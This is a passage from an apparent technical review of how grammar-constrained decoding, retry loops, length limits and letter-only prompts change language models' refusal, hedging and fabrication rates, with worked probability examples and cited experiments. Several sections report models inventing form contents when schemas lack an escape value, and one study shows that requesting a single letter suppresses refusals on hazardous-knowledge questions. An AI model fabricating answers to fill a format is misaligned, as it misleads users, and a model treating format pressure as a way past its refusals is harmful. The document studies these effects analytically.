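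The KL decomposition still holds, because it applies to any distribution P. Exact conditioning is therefore always the smallest change to the trained model, measured in KL divergence, that satisfies the grammar. But it no longer follows that the result is the best valid distribution under the reward.

The weakness is most serious when the valid mass is tiny. The shortfall from ideal tuning, β × KL(P ‖ P\*), splits exactly into three parts:

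- the error in the split between valid and invalid outputs
- the error among valid outputs, multiplied by Z
- the error among invalid outputs, multiplied by 1 − Z

Errors among valid outputs therefore affect the objective only in proportion to Z, the total probability of valid outputs. For the balanced brackets that Nie and colleagues tested, Z was about one in ten million. With Z that small, training could leave the odds between valid outputs wrong by a factor of a hundred and lose less than a millionth of β on the objective. Training on the model's own samples would almost never produce a valid output, so the reward would almost never apply to one directly.

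The KL penalty also does little to protect these outputs. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages a model from producing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not from losing good outputs that the reference model covered. Tuning may still change the probabilities of rare outputs as a side effect, because all outputs share the same weights. When the valid mass is tiny, exact conditioning divides the probabilities of valid outputs by a very small number, so these side effects shape the whole resulting distribution. None of these papers measures how this affects refusals.

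Describing the schema in the prompt should help, since it makes valid outputs more common and so more likely to be among those that tuning covered. But changing the prompt also changes the distribution that exact conditioning is supposed to preserve.

### Asking for JSON changes the answers

A language model's probabilities depend on the prompt, and so does the reward used in tuning. A rater may prefer an explanation of missing evidence when the prompt asks a question, but a completed form when the prompt asks for one. Each prompt therefore has its own exact distribution. Only some services add a description of the format to the prompt, so the same model and schema can have different exact distributions on two services.

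In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (July 2026) measured the effect of requesting structured output alone. Parikh gave each model 31 short requests, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", four times. One version of the prompt asked for a single word in plain text, and the other asked for a small JSON object containing the word. Neither version used a token mask.

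The JSON request moved answers towards the most popular ones. For "Pick a word", the top answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64% of responses, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Parikh also scored how unexpected each model's answers were, given the answers of the other 43 models, and the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Individually, only six models changed significantly, all towards the common answers. The top answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. Some models switched completely: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never named "cerulean" as a colour in plain text but always did in JSON, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra switched from "mango" to "apple" in all twenty repetitions.

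XML had a similar effect to JSON, but YAML and CSV had no significant effect. Plain square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh takes this as a sign that the cause is mainly training for tool use, where models learn to answer in JSON and XML. If so, tuning has taught the models to behave differently in different formats, and a developer who wants to preserve what tuning taught has to decide which behavior to preserve.

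Parikh added schema enforcement to the JSON request for the 36 models whose providers supported it. The average score was 1.79 bits in plain text, 1.56 with the request alone and 1.53 with enforcement, so the request accounts for nearly all of the change. However, 43 of the 44 models produced the requested JSON at least 90% of the time without enforcement. Their valid mass Z was therefore already high, which left masking little room to change the results, since the distortion can't exceed 1 − Z. The result may not carry over to long schemas or to models that often break the format. Parikh also used one wording per format, and providers enforced the schema in different ways. The study shows that a format request can change which answer a model picks. It didn't test whether a request changes how often models decline, because no question gave them a reason to refuse.

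A format request can also affect whether answers are correct. Hengxin Fan (2026) tested models on hard competition mathematics in *Capacity, Not Format*. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% when asked to reason step by step, 80.7% with a detailed prose prompt, and 52.5% when the prompt asked for the same details as JSON. Much of the drop from prose to JSON came from answers that ran out of tokens. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores barely changed.

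The same study compared several ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The model scored 60% in free text, 51% with an API setting that guarantees JSON without a particular schema, and 34% with the long JSON prompt and no enforcement. It scored 10% with a forced function call, which left no room for visible reasoning. Either the request for a format or its enforcement can lower the score more, depending on what each lets the model write. An experiment on masking therefore has to keep the prompt fixed, so that the effect of the request is not mistaken for an effect of the mask.

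### Temperature

Temperature is another choice that precedes conditioning. At each step, a temperature of T raises every next-token probability to the power 1 ÷ T and rescales them to sum to 1. In the colour example, suppose that only the end marker and one other token can follow each colour word. At a temperature of 0.5, exact conditioning then gives "green", "blue" and "red" probabilities of about 0.72, 0.05 and 0.23, instead of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35. The valid mass falls from 0.100 to 0.021, because the lower temperature favours the prose replies, which were already more probable.

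Exact conditioning gives different probabilities at different temperatures, and each set is exact for its own temperature. The tuning objective is defined on the model's unmodified probabilities, so exact conditioning is linked to the constrained optimum only at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, the model gives all its probability to a single output. If that output is invalid, valid outputs have a total probability of zero and exact conditioning is undefined.

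Parikh requested a temperature of 1 but notes that not all commercial providers honour the setting. To check whether some of them lower it for JSON, Parikh counted how often a model repeated itself within a category. The ratio of distinct answers to samples fell only from 0.42 to 0.39, which suggests that hidden temperature changes don't explain the shift in answers.

### How text splits into tokens

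A model usually puts most of a text's probability on one familiar way of splitting it into tokens. A mask can allow the text but forbid that split, forcing the model to use a token sequence it would rarely generate.

Early tools often rejected tokens that the grammar should have allowed. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, traced the problem to what they call bridge tokens, which cover parts of two neighbouring units of the grammar. For instance, a space and an opening quotation mark are separate units in a JSON grammar but may form one token in the model's vocabulary. A naive parser accepts only tokens that lie within a single unit, so it rejects the combined token, and the model has to continue with a less probable token, such as a tab.

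A naive mask can reduce accuracy substantially. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer grade-school mathematics problems in JSON. It solved 41.5% of them without a constraint and 30.8% under the naive mask. It solved 41.8% with their system, DOMINO, which permits every bridge token that can lead to a valid output. An intermediate version that looked only one unit further ahead than the naive mask did worst, at 10%. About 95% of the unconstrained outputs were already well formed, so a correct mask would seldom need to change them. The naive mask lowered accuracy because it rejected tokens that could have led to valid outputs.

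Engines that insert forced text without running the model can cause a similar problem, because a separate program chooses how to split that text into tokens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compared outputs by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable under the model. In one example, perplexity was 4.17 for unconstrained text and about 25 for text built around an inserted template.

These failures are separate from the distortion described in the previous section. Even exact conditioning on the token sequences that a naive mask permits would exclude the splits the model normally uses. DOMINO corrects the set of permitted tokens, so every valid output of the unconstrained model remains available. It still rescales token probabilities one step at a time, so it can give those outputs the wrong overall probabilities.

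## When does masking move probability away from refusals and hedges?

Masking can make refusals rarer than exact conditioning does only if the grammar allows them. A refusal may lie outside the grammar, like a prose apology when the format is JSON. It may also be a branch of the grammar, such as an escape value in an enum, or ordinary wording inside a free-text field. Masking has a different effect in each case. The examples below use constructed probabilities, and measured figures appear with their source.

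### Refusals outside the grammar

If the grammar allows no output that declines the request, masking and exact conditioning both give refusals a probability of zero. They may still assign different probabilities to the outputs the grammar allows.

The same is true of a loop that discards invalid outputs and tries again. The loop returns a valid string w on the first attempt with probability P(w), on the second with probability (1 − Z) × P(w), and so on, where Z is the valid mass. The total is

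P(w) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = P(w) ÷ Z

which is the exact conditional distribution. Park and colleagues make the same point about rejection sampling, the general name for this procedure. A developer who avoids masks and writes a retry loop instead will therefore filter out prose refusals just as completely.

In practice, such loops limit the number of attempts. *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) describes a version that generates up to a fixed number of complete outputs and checks whether any of them satisfies the constraint. Suppose a model declines in prose so often that its valid mass is 0.02. With a cap of five attempts, all of them will fail about 90% of the time, and the software will report an error. With a cap of 200, the loop returns a completed form about 98% of the time. A masked decoder always returns one on the first attempt. Under the low cap, refusals still show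 up in the error rate, even though they aren't returned as outputs. Masking removes that evidence of them.

### The odds of a refusal that the grammar allows

Now suppose that every valid output starts with either "declined" or "answered". Let P(declined) and P(answered) be the model's probabilities for these two openings, and treat each as a single token for now. Masking divides both by the same number, so their ratio stays the same:

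masked odds of refusing = P(declined) ÷ P(answered)

Exact conditioning first multiplies each probability by the opening's future validity Φ, the probability that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid output:

exact odds of refusing = [P(declined) × Φ(declined)] ÷ [P(answered) × Φ(answered)]

Substituting the first line into the second gives

exact odds = masked odds × Φ(declined) ÷ Φ(answered)

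Masking therefore produces too few refusals if the model is more likely to stay within the grammar after "declined" than after "answered", and too many if it is less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the refusal rate is correct, even if both are small.

Suppose a model starts its output with "declined" with probability 0.30, "answered" with probability 0.20, and prose otherwise. The mask removes the prose, so the masked decoder refuses in 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 60% of its outputs. The table compares this with exact conditioning for three pairs of future validities.

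| Future validity after "declined" | Future validity after "answered" | Refusals under masking | Refusals under exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 60% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 60% | 33% |

In the second row, valid refusals have a total probability of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 and valid answers 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06, so refusals make up 0.27 ÷ 0.33, or about 82%, of the valid outputs. Swapping the two future validities gives 0.09 for refusals and 0.18 for answers, and the refusal share falls to a third. Masking gives refusals a 60% share in every row because it never uses the future validities.

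The mask also removes the same 0.50 of probability in every row, so the amount removed at this step doesn't show whether the refusal rate is too high or too low. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) recorded this amount for three small models that had to name one of ten tools, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. In the two larger models, the mask was more likely to overturn a correct "None" when it removed more probability at the first token, but the smallest model showed no clear relationship. Lee compared masked outputs with unmasked ones, always taking the most probable token, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between masking and exact conditioning, but it suggests that the removed probability is an unreliable guide to lost refusals.

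The formula assumes that the two branches share the same text until they separate at a single point. If fields with variable content come before that point, the formula applies separately to each possible text before it, and the overall refusal rate also depends on how often each method produces each of those texts.

### Why future validity differs between branches

Future validity after "answered" can be low because the model starts an answer and then adds a caveat. Suppose the grammar allows only "yes" or "no" after "answered", followed by the end of the output. Without this constraint, the model might write "answered: yes, although the receipt is missing" or something similar 70% of the time. Masking lets it write "yes" and then permits only the end marker, which removes the caveat. Masking leaves the probability of starting an answer unchanged, while exact conditioning lowers it because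 most texts that start this way are invalid.

After "declined", future validity is low if the model tends to follow a refusal with prose that the grammar forbids. It might write "declined because no receipt was attached" when the grammar requires the output to end after the first word. Tuning that rewards well-explained refusals would probably encourage this. In Usman's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes ignored the schema and returned its own JSON object with a status and a reason, which would be invalid under a grammar without a reason field. Masking cuts off the explanation and keeps the refusal, whereas exact conditioning counts the explained refusal as invalid and so makes refusing less likely.

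Spelling can have the same effect. Suppose the escape value is "insufficient_evidence" but the model usually writes "insufficient data". It starts with "insufficient" with probability 0.30 and then continues with "_evidence" a tenth of the time. Answers start with probability 0.20 and have a future validity of 0.9. Both spellings express a refusal, but exact conditioning counts only the one in the schema, so refusals make up 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.18) = 14% of its outputs. Under masking they make up 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 60%, because once the model has written "insufficient", the grammar forces the rest.

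One reference point for the refusal rate a developer should want is how often the unconstrained model declines in any form. Suppose that all the prose openings in the table's example are refusals. When future validity is 0.9 after "declined" and 0.3 after "answered", the model gives a plain, valid answer in 0.20 × 0.3 = 6% of its outputs. If the remaining answers all break off into caveats, it refuses or hedges in the other 94%. Exact conditioning refuses in 82% of outputs and masking in 60%, so the format accounts for 12 points of the drop from 94% and masking for another 22.

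With the two values swapped, masking stays closer than exact conditioning to the model's own refusal rate. The model starts an answer 20% of the time and declines in the other 80%, usually with an explanation. Refusals make up 60% of outputs under masking but only 33% under exact conditioning. As in the earlier refund example, the grammar excludes most of the model's refusals, and exact conditioning does not add their probability to that of a valid refusal with the same meaning.

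A developer who finds a gap between the two methods therefore needs to know what the invalid continuations contain. One way to check is to sample a few hundred continuations of each opening from the unconstrained model. The share that end validly estimates the opening's future validity, and reading the rest shows whether they contain caveats, explanations or formatting habits. If most of the invalid answers turn into caveats, exact conditioning moves the refusal rate in the direction developers intended when they tuned the model, but if most are full answers followed by a friendly closing line, it makes answers rarer for a reason unrelated to caution.

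The correction also has little effect if the model hardly ever starts the refusing branch. If the masked odds of refusing are 1 to 500, a threefold difference in future validity raises them to 3 to 500, and the refusal rate stays below 1%. Some of the open models Usman tested may be in this position, since they didn't use the escape value on the most important fields even when the grammar allowed it.

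### Hedges inside a free string

Inside a free-text field, masking usually has little effect on hedging. A JSON string can contain almost any wording, so the mask removes very little probability, and "possibly" is about as likely to lead to a valid ending as "certainly". A free string therefore nearly meets the condition under which Nie and colleagues showed that masking is exact. One small exception is that JSON forbids raw line breaks inside a string, so a hedge that the model would put in a new paragraph has a lower future validity than one in the same sentence.

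However, a hedge in a text field doesn't correct the other fields. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket with no transcript, the model wrote in the text field that no quote was available. It still picked a mood for the customer from the enum, so a program that reads only the enum would miss the hedge.

### Length limits

Even in a free string, a length limit can make some openings more likely than others to lead to a valid output, because hedged sentences tend to be longer than plain ones. Suppose a schema allows a short "answer" field, and the model opens with a hedge, such as "The records suggest", with probability 0.70 and a plain claim with probability 0.30. Without the constraint, it would finish within the limit 10% of the time after a hedged opening and 95% of the time after a plain one.

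| | Hedged opening | Plain opening |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Future validity under the limit | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Share under masking | 70% | 30% |
| Share under exact conditioning | 20% | 80% |

Exact conditioning favours short unhedged answers here because the model can finish them within the length limit. Under masking, the model starts a hedge as often as it does without constraints, but the mask cuts off most hedged answers. Of all masked outputs, 63% are hedged strings that reach the limit, where the mask permits only the closing quotation mark. These strings are valid JSON, but many end mid-sentence.

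The position of the caveat in the sentence also matters. A reader can tell that "The records suggest that the payment" is unfinished. But if masking cuts off "The payment was approved, although the receipt is missing" after four words, the output is "The payment was approved", a complete and confident claim. Masking has removed a hedge that the model was about to write, and nothing in the output shows that it is missing.

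Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, demonstrate the same failure with a limit on word length. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using words longer than five letters. Masking produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", because a word like "mortgage" doesn't break the limit until its sixth letter. Conditioning on the limit shifts probability towards early tokens that the model can complete within it. Their method, which approximates this conditioning, produced full sentences of short words.

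Many limits on the output are not part of the grammar. For example, a service may stop generation after a fixed number of tokens, which an ordinary mask does not account for. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, tested several existing constrained decoders with the limit set about 10% above the length of the correct answer. Only 1% to 36% of the outputs were valid JSON, depending on the decoder, the model and the search method, partly because the models used up tokens on spaces and line breaks.

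The TruncProof system permits a token only if a valid ending still fits within the remaining token budget. All of its outputs were valid JSON, but with the small model Gemma2-2B and top-token decoding, only 21% matched the correct answer. A tree search that tried possible completions before choosing each token raised this to 58%. Like an ordinary mask, TruncProof's mask checks whether an ending is possible but not how probable it is under the model. The tasks had definite answers, so these results show how a tight budget damages content in general but don't measure the effect on hedges.

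Retrying after a cut-off can reduce the share of hedged outputs. In the example with the "answer" field, suppose the software enforces the limit by stopping generation, discarding any unfinished object and trying again. Hedged outputs that finish in time make up 7% of all attempts, and plain ones make up 28.5%. The software therefore returns plain claims 80% of the time, the same as exact conditioning, although 70% of its attempts begin with a hedge. A developer who sees only the accepted outputs would conclude that the model rarely hedges.

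A tight length limit can also make short refusals more common and long hedges less common. An escape value such as null is short, while an answer may need a whole paragraph. Suppose a model chooses null with probability 0.10 and always finishes it within the limit, but starts an answer with probability 0.90 and finishes only a fifth of the answers it starts. The model then refuses 10% of the time under masking and 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.18) = 36% of the time under exact conditioning.

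Because a grammar also determines where an output ends, switching on a mask often imposes a limit on length at the same time. Lee separated the two effects by testing the same prompts in three ways:

- free generation of up to 256 tokens
- generation that stopped at the first line break
- generation that stopped at the first line break and used a mask allowing only the tool names and "None"

For the smallest model with Korean queries, stopping early lowered the rate of correct abstention by 20.0 points and adding the mask raised it by 19.5, so comparing only free and masked generation would have shown a difference of just half a point. Across the six combinations of model and language, the combined change ranged from −29.5 to +1.5 points, and stopping early never produced a clear improvement.

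Lee also looked at 698 correct abstentions that appeared only after the mask was added to the early stop. In 545 of them, the unmasked one-line output had contained no readable answer, so the mask had mostly repaired broken formatting. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and ran without the chat format they were tuned on, so the size of the effects may be quite different in a deployed system. The comparison still shows why an experiment on masking should apply the same stopping rule with and without the mask.

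### When the decoder always takes the top token

The examples so far mostly assume sampling. At temperature 0, the decoder can fail to output an escape value even when masking gives refusals the right overall probability.

Suppose a model filling in a form begins with "answered" with probability 0.45, "declined" with probability 0.40, and prose otherwise. After "declined", the output ends. After "answered", the model must choose one of twelve causes, the most likely of which has probability 0.20. Both branches have a future validity of 0.95, so masking and exact conditioning both produce refusals in 47% of sampled outputs on average.

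Top-token decoding always picks "answered", because 0.45 is more than 0.40, and then picks the most likely cause. The resulting string has probability 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.086. The refusal has probability 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, which makes it the most probable valid string by a factor of more than four. The decoder never returns it because the answers' combined probability is higher at the first step, although each answer is much less probable than the refusal. Correcting for future validity wouldn't help, since it is the same for both openings.

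In other cases the correction helps. If "answered" has probability 0.25 and a future validity of 0.3, while "declined" has probability 0.20 and a future validity of 0.9, the mask alone always leads to an answer at temperature 0. Multiplying by the future validities gives 0.075 for "answered" and 0.18 for "declined", which makes "declined" the top token. At this temperature, a fairly small error in the weights can change the result from always answering to always refusing, or the reverse.

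Searching for the most probable valid string would recover the escape value in both examples, but it can also produce far too many refusals. Lew and colleagues note that the most probable string tends to be short, because the probability of longer texts is divided among many variants. In their example, a wide search for the best continuation of "The Fed says" returned "no", which the model would write only about eight times in a million.

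An escape value has the same advantage, since there is usually only one way to write it. Suppose it has a probability of 0.10, and each of twenty possible answers has a probability of 0.04. The search returns a refusal every time, although exact conditioning would produce one in only 11% of outputs.

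## What do tuned models do when the format leaves little room to refuse?

In *PhantomFill*, Usman gave thirteen models inputs that lacked the evidence needed to answer a question, and varied only the format of the reply. The formats covered all three ways a grammar can handle a refusal: excluding it, giving it its own branch, or allowing it inside a free-text field. GPT-5.5 invented answers only when the format gave it no way to decline, while most of the small models invented them in every format, including plain prose.

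### Forms with no evidence to fill them

The main test used forty social media posts on topics such as health claims, city policy and personal finance. Models were asked how people were reacting to each post, but they saw only engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, and not the text of any reply. Any specific description of the reaction had to be invented, so a short program could score the JSON outputs by checking whether the fields held escape values. A control version of each post included three replies that agreed with each other, to detect any model that declined regardless of the evidence.

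Every model saw the posts in three formats:

- free text of two to four sentences
- a JSON schema with escape values, "insufficient_evidence" for enums and null for strings and lists
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape values, which asked for a mood from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

The prompt described the schema, but no mask enforced it, so a model could still refuse in prose. Usman ran nine open models locally and reached GPT-5.5 and three Claude models through their vendors' command-line tools. Each combination of model and format had 40 trials, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 in each JSON format. The table shows how often the models fabricated a reaction.

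| Model | Free text | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It fabricated an answer once in forty free-text trials, never when the JSON fields allowed escape values, and every time when the fields were required and had no escape values. JSON led it to invent answers only when it had no way to decline. Forty trials are enough to establish a difference this large, since the 95% confidence interval for the fabrication rate is 91% to 100% with required fields and 0% to 13% with free text.

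Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. It refused all 40 times when the fields were required, explaining in prose why it could not fill them in. It filled in the form when escape values were available, and fabricated in 58% of trials. Adding escape values made this model's results worse, perhaps because the form no longer looked impossible to complete. Opus 4.8 also refused the required fields in 39 of 53 trials. Enforcing the same schema with a mask or exact conditioning would have prevented every refusal written as prose, because prose breaks the format.

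Usman concludes that the form itself causes fabrication, but this is hard to tell for most of the models because they already fabricated so often in free text that the rate had little room to rise. The average rate across the thirteen models was 75% in free text, 77% with escape values and 85% with required fields. The claim that all nine open models ignored the escape values is also too strong, since Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of the trials that offered them.

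The free-text figures depend on a language model that judged whether each reply made an unsupported claim. A second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. That is adequate for detecting a jump from 2% to 100% but less so for smaller differences. The vendors' tools may also have added system prompts. Usman argues that these would have weakened the measured effect, but a coding tool's prompt might well stress following the requested format, which would strengthen the effect. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, it used synthetic inputs in English, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

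A further test added a system instruction that forbade the models to infer sentiment. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for GPT-5.5 or for three of the open models, which had ten trials each. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it set every field to null. The schema did not allow null, so an enforced grammar would have blocked that reply too.

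### Enums and strings

Usman also wrote twenty support tickets. Each listed details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, and included a note that the call had no transcript. The models had to report the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0% of trials in free text, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields, this time with 20 trials per format.

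The fields contributed unequally to that 100%. GPT-5.5 invented a mood in all 20 trials, calling the customer "frustrated" based on a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials. The complaints field was a list with a minimum length, but its items could apparently hold a disclaimer most of the time. It never invented a quote, because the quote field had room for a disclaimer.

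The Claude models never fabricated on the tickets in any format. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. General caution doesn't explain the refusals, because all three Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly when the transcript was present. Yet Sonnet had described the mood of an unseen crowd in 90% of trials. The difference may be that the ticket form asked for a customer's exact words, which makes invention more obvious than it is in a summary of public opinion. A refusal rate measured on one form is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same model.

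### The same form under an enforced grammar

For five of the open models, Usman then enforced the schema with a mask, so they could no longer refuse in prose. The models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials when fields were required and had no escape values, and in every trial when the grammar included escape values.

A model could use an escape value in any of four fields. None of the five models used it for the mood, the themes or the quote, the fields that decide whether a reply counts as a fabrication. Two of them used it for a less important field, the level of controversy: Qwen2.5 7B in 9 of 40 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 3 of 40. A typical reply of this kind called the mood positive, listed three themes, invented a quote, and then gave "insufficient_evidence" for the controversy. (Usman's text counts 203 trials, although the five table rows of 40 add up to 200.)

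Usman takes the pattern to mean that the models noticed the escape value but avoided it where using it would mean giving no answer. The other conditions suggest a simpler explanation, that the mask had almost no refusals to remove. Without it, the same five models had fabricated in 82% to 100% of free-text trials and in 98% to 100% of trials with escape values. The result shows that a reachable escape value is of little use if the model seldom declines in any format. The enforced test did not include GPT-5.5 or the Claude models, which did sometimes refuse without the mask.

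### A separate field for the decision

Two of those five models declined almost every time in a different experiment with an enforced grammar. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the smaller Phi-4-mini questions to answer from five retrieved passages. The grammar required a JSON object whose first field was a decision, either "answer" or "abstain", followed by fields for the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning.

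When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the time if the prompt told them to abstain in such cases. Without that instruction, Llama and Qwen still answered less than 4% of the time, but Phi-4-mini answered 26.7% of the questions in one of the two sets. The prompt without the instruction still included both options, answering and abstaining, in its description of the JSON format.

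The contrast with *PhantomFill* shows that small models can use an escape value under a mask. It doesn't show why the results differ, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Setiawan's models had to make one explicit decision before writing any content, whereas Usman's had to decline each field separately. The tasks also differed. A passage about the wrong subject is easy to recognise as unhelpful, but a model may be tempted to guess the mood from thousands of likes. Setiawan also used compressed versions of the models and always took the most probable token.

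The models did much worse when the evidence was misleading. Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as another person's name, and left the correct answer out of the other four. The models were told to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, but they still answered 41.6% of the time on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A fluent false passage appears to contain enough information to answer. Every reply used the same grammar, so there is no sign that the format caused these failures.

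A third prompt told the models to reason step by step about the evidence before deciding, but it lowered the average only to 37.8%. The grammar may explain part of this weak result, because it required the models to output a decision before any reasoning. A required field order can prevent models from following an instruction even when the grammar allows every answer the prompt asks for.

### Choosing a tool or "None"

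Lee's tool-selection experiment with small Qwen3 models compares results with and without the mask, which Setiawan's does not. The table gives the share of correct "None" answers on questions that no tool fitted. In both columns, the prompt was the same and offered "None" as an option, and each reply ended at the first line break.

| Model and language of the question | Without mask | With mask |
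|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, English | 59.0% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, Korean | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, English | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, Korean | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, English | 57.0% | 48.2% |
| 4 billion parameters, Korean | 57.7% | 59.7% |

The mask lowered correct abstention in four of the six cases and raised it substantially in one. On questions that needed a tool, it raised accuracy in all six, by 5.9 to 32.5 points. A developer who tests only those questions would see an improvement and miss the drop in correct abstention.

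*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a similar loss with an enum that included "None". On questions from the same benchmark with no suitable tool, Qwen2.5 3B's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. The paper suggests that the enum biases models towards naming a tool, but the constrained replies also had to be JSON objects, so the drop reflects both the mask and the change of format. On a different benchmark, constrained decoding raised Qwen2.5 7B's tool-selection accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1% by removing format errors.

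In Lee's design the prompt cannot explain the difference, and "None" is always available in the grammar. Two explanations remain. The first is that Lee's scoring accepted longer refusals, such as "None of these tools apply" or "None" after some preamble, but the grammar allowed only the word itself. If a model's usual refusal starts with "There", the mask removes that opening, and the most probable remaining token may be part of a tool's name. Exact conditioning would also exclude the longer refusal. The second explanation is that the mask gave "None" too little weight among the valid answers. Comparing masked with unmasked outputs can't distinguish the two.

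### Scoring the first letter

The shortest common format is a single letter. In many multiple-choice benchmarks, the evaluator reads the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply and records the option letter with the highest probability. This method, called first-token scoring, takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. It assumes that the highest-scoring letter is the answer the model would give if it wrote a reply.

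Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested that assumption on six open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions on public issues and presented each with its options in ten different orders. A trained classifier, which was 99% accurate in their tests, extracted the chosen option from each written reply.

The best-scoring letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 9.0% for Mixtral.

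Refusals were a major reason for the mismatches on the survey questions. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of them, either by choosing a listed option called "Refused" or by declining in its own words. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but first-token scoring recorded a letter for each. Many mismatches had other causes, such as replies that opened with "Sure" and named an option later. Stricter requests for a letter generally reduced refusals, but some remained.

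A letter's score can also depend more on the prompt than on the question. When the prompt included a sample question with "C" as its answer, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest score about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction without a sample. The written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

First-token scoring is equivalent to masking every first token except the listed letters and taking the most probable one. It introduces no distortion relative to exact conditioning if the only constraint is that the reply must start with a listed letter. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" in 90% of cases, as the start of a refusal, with "C" in 6% and with "A" in 4%. Any continuation after "C" or "A" is valid, so both letters have a future validity of 1. Masking and exact conditioning therefore both give C a probability of 60% and A 40%.

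Those figures are correct for the tenth of replies that start with a letter. The mismatch arises because the other nine tenths, including all the refusals, lie outside the constraint. No correction to the sampling would bring them back. (If the reply must also end after the letter, the two methods agree only when the model is equally likely to stop after each one.)

### Asking for a letter

The models that Wang and colleagues tested often refused even when the prompt asked for a letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two later models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, almost never refused such prompts. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They also sampled several free-text replies to each question in a version without the options.

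For each multiple-choice question, the researchers took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, without a mask, and counted a refusal if it was not one of the four letters. Refusals were close to zero by this measure, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its free-text replies. The models also answered the questions refused in free text correctly about as often as the others. A good score on such a benchmark therefore shows that a model knows the answers, but the model may still refuse to give them in free text.

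Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in free text but answered correctly as multiple choice, and tested which part of the prompt caused the difference. They estimated refusal by the probability that the first token was "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. With only the question and options, this probability was about 0.5. Adding a sentence explaining that the question was multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Results were similar for three wordings of the instruction, and when it was moved between the system prompt and the user's message.

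The loss therefore happened before any grammar could take effect. Once the prompt has moved most of the probability to the letters, a mask has little left to remove at the first token.

To look for a mechanism inside the models, the researchers also used the tuned lens, which estimates the token a model would predict from each of its successive layers. In multiple-choice prompts, the correct letter's probability rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. In free-text prompts, the probability of a refusal rose gradually over many layers.

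Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether answer selection suppresses refusals by switching off attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. They chose the ten heads that most raised the scores of the four answer letters. In Llama, the correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

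This supports the idea that the two processes compete, but the effect is small. The refusal token recovered to only about a tenth of the 0.5 it had when the prompt didn't ask for a letter, so something else must cause most of the suppression. In Qwen3 8B, the letters were more robust, and refusals didn't return at all. The behavioural result holds for both models, but the attention-head explanation has causal support in only one.

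### When every option is wrong

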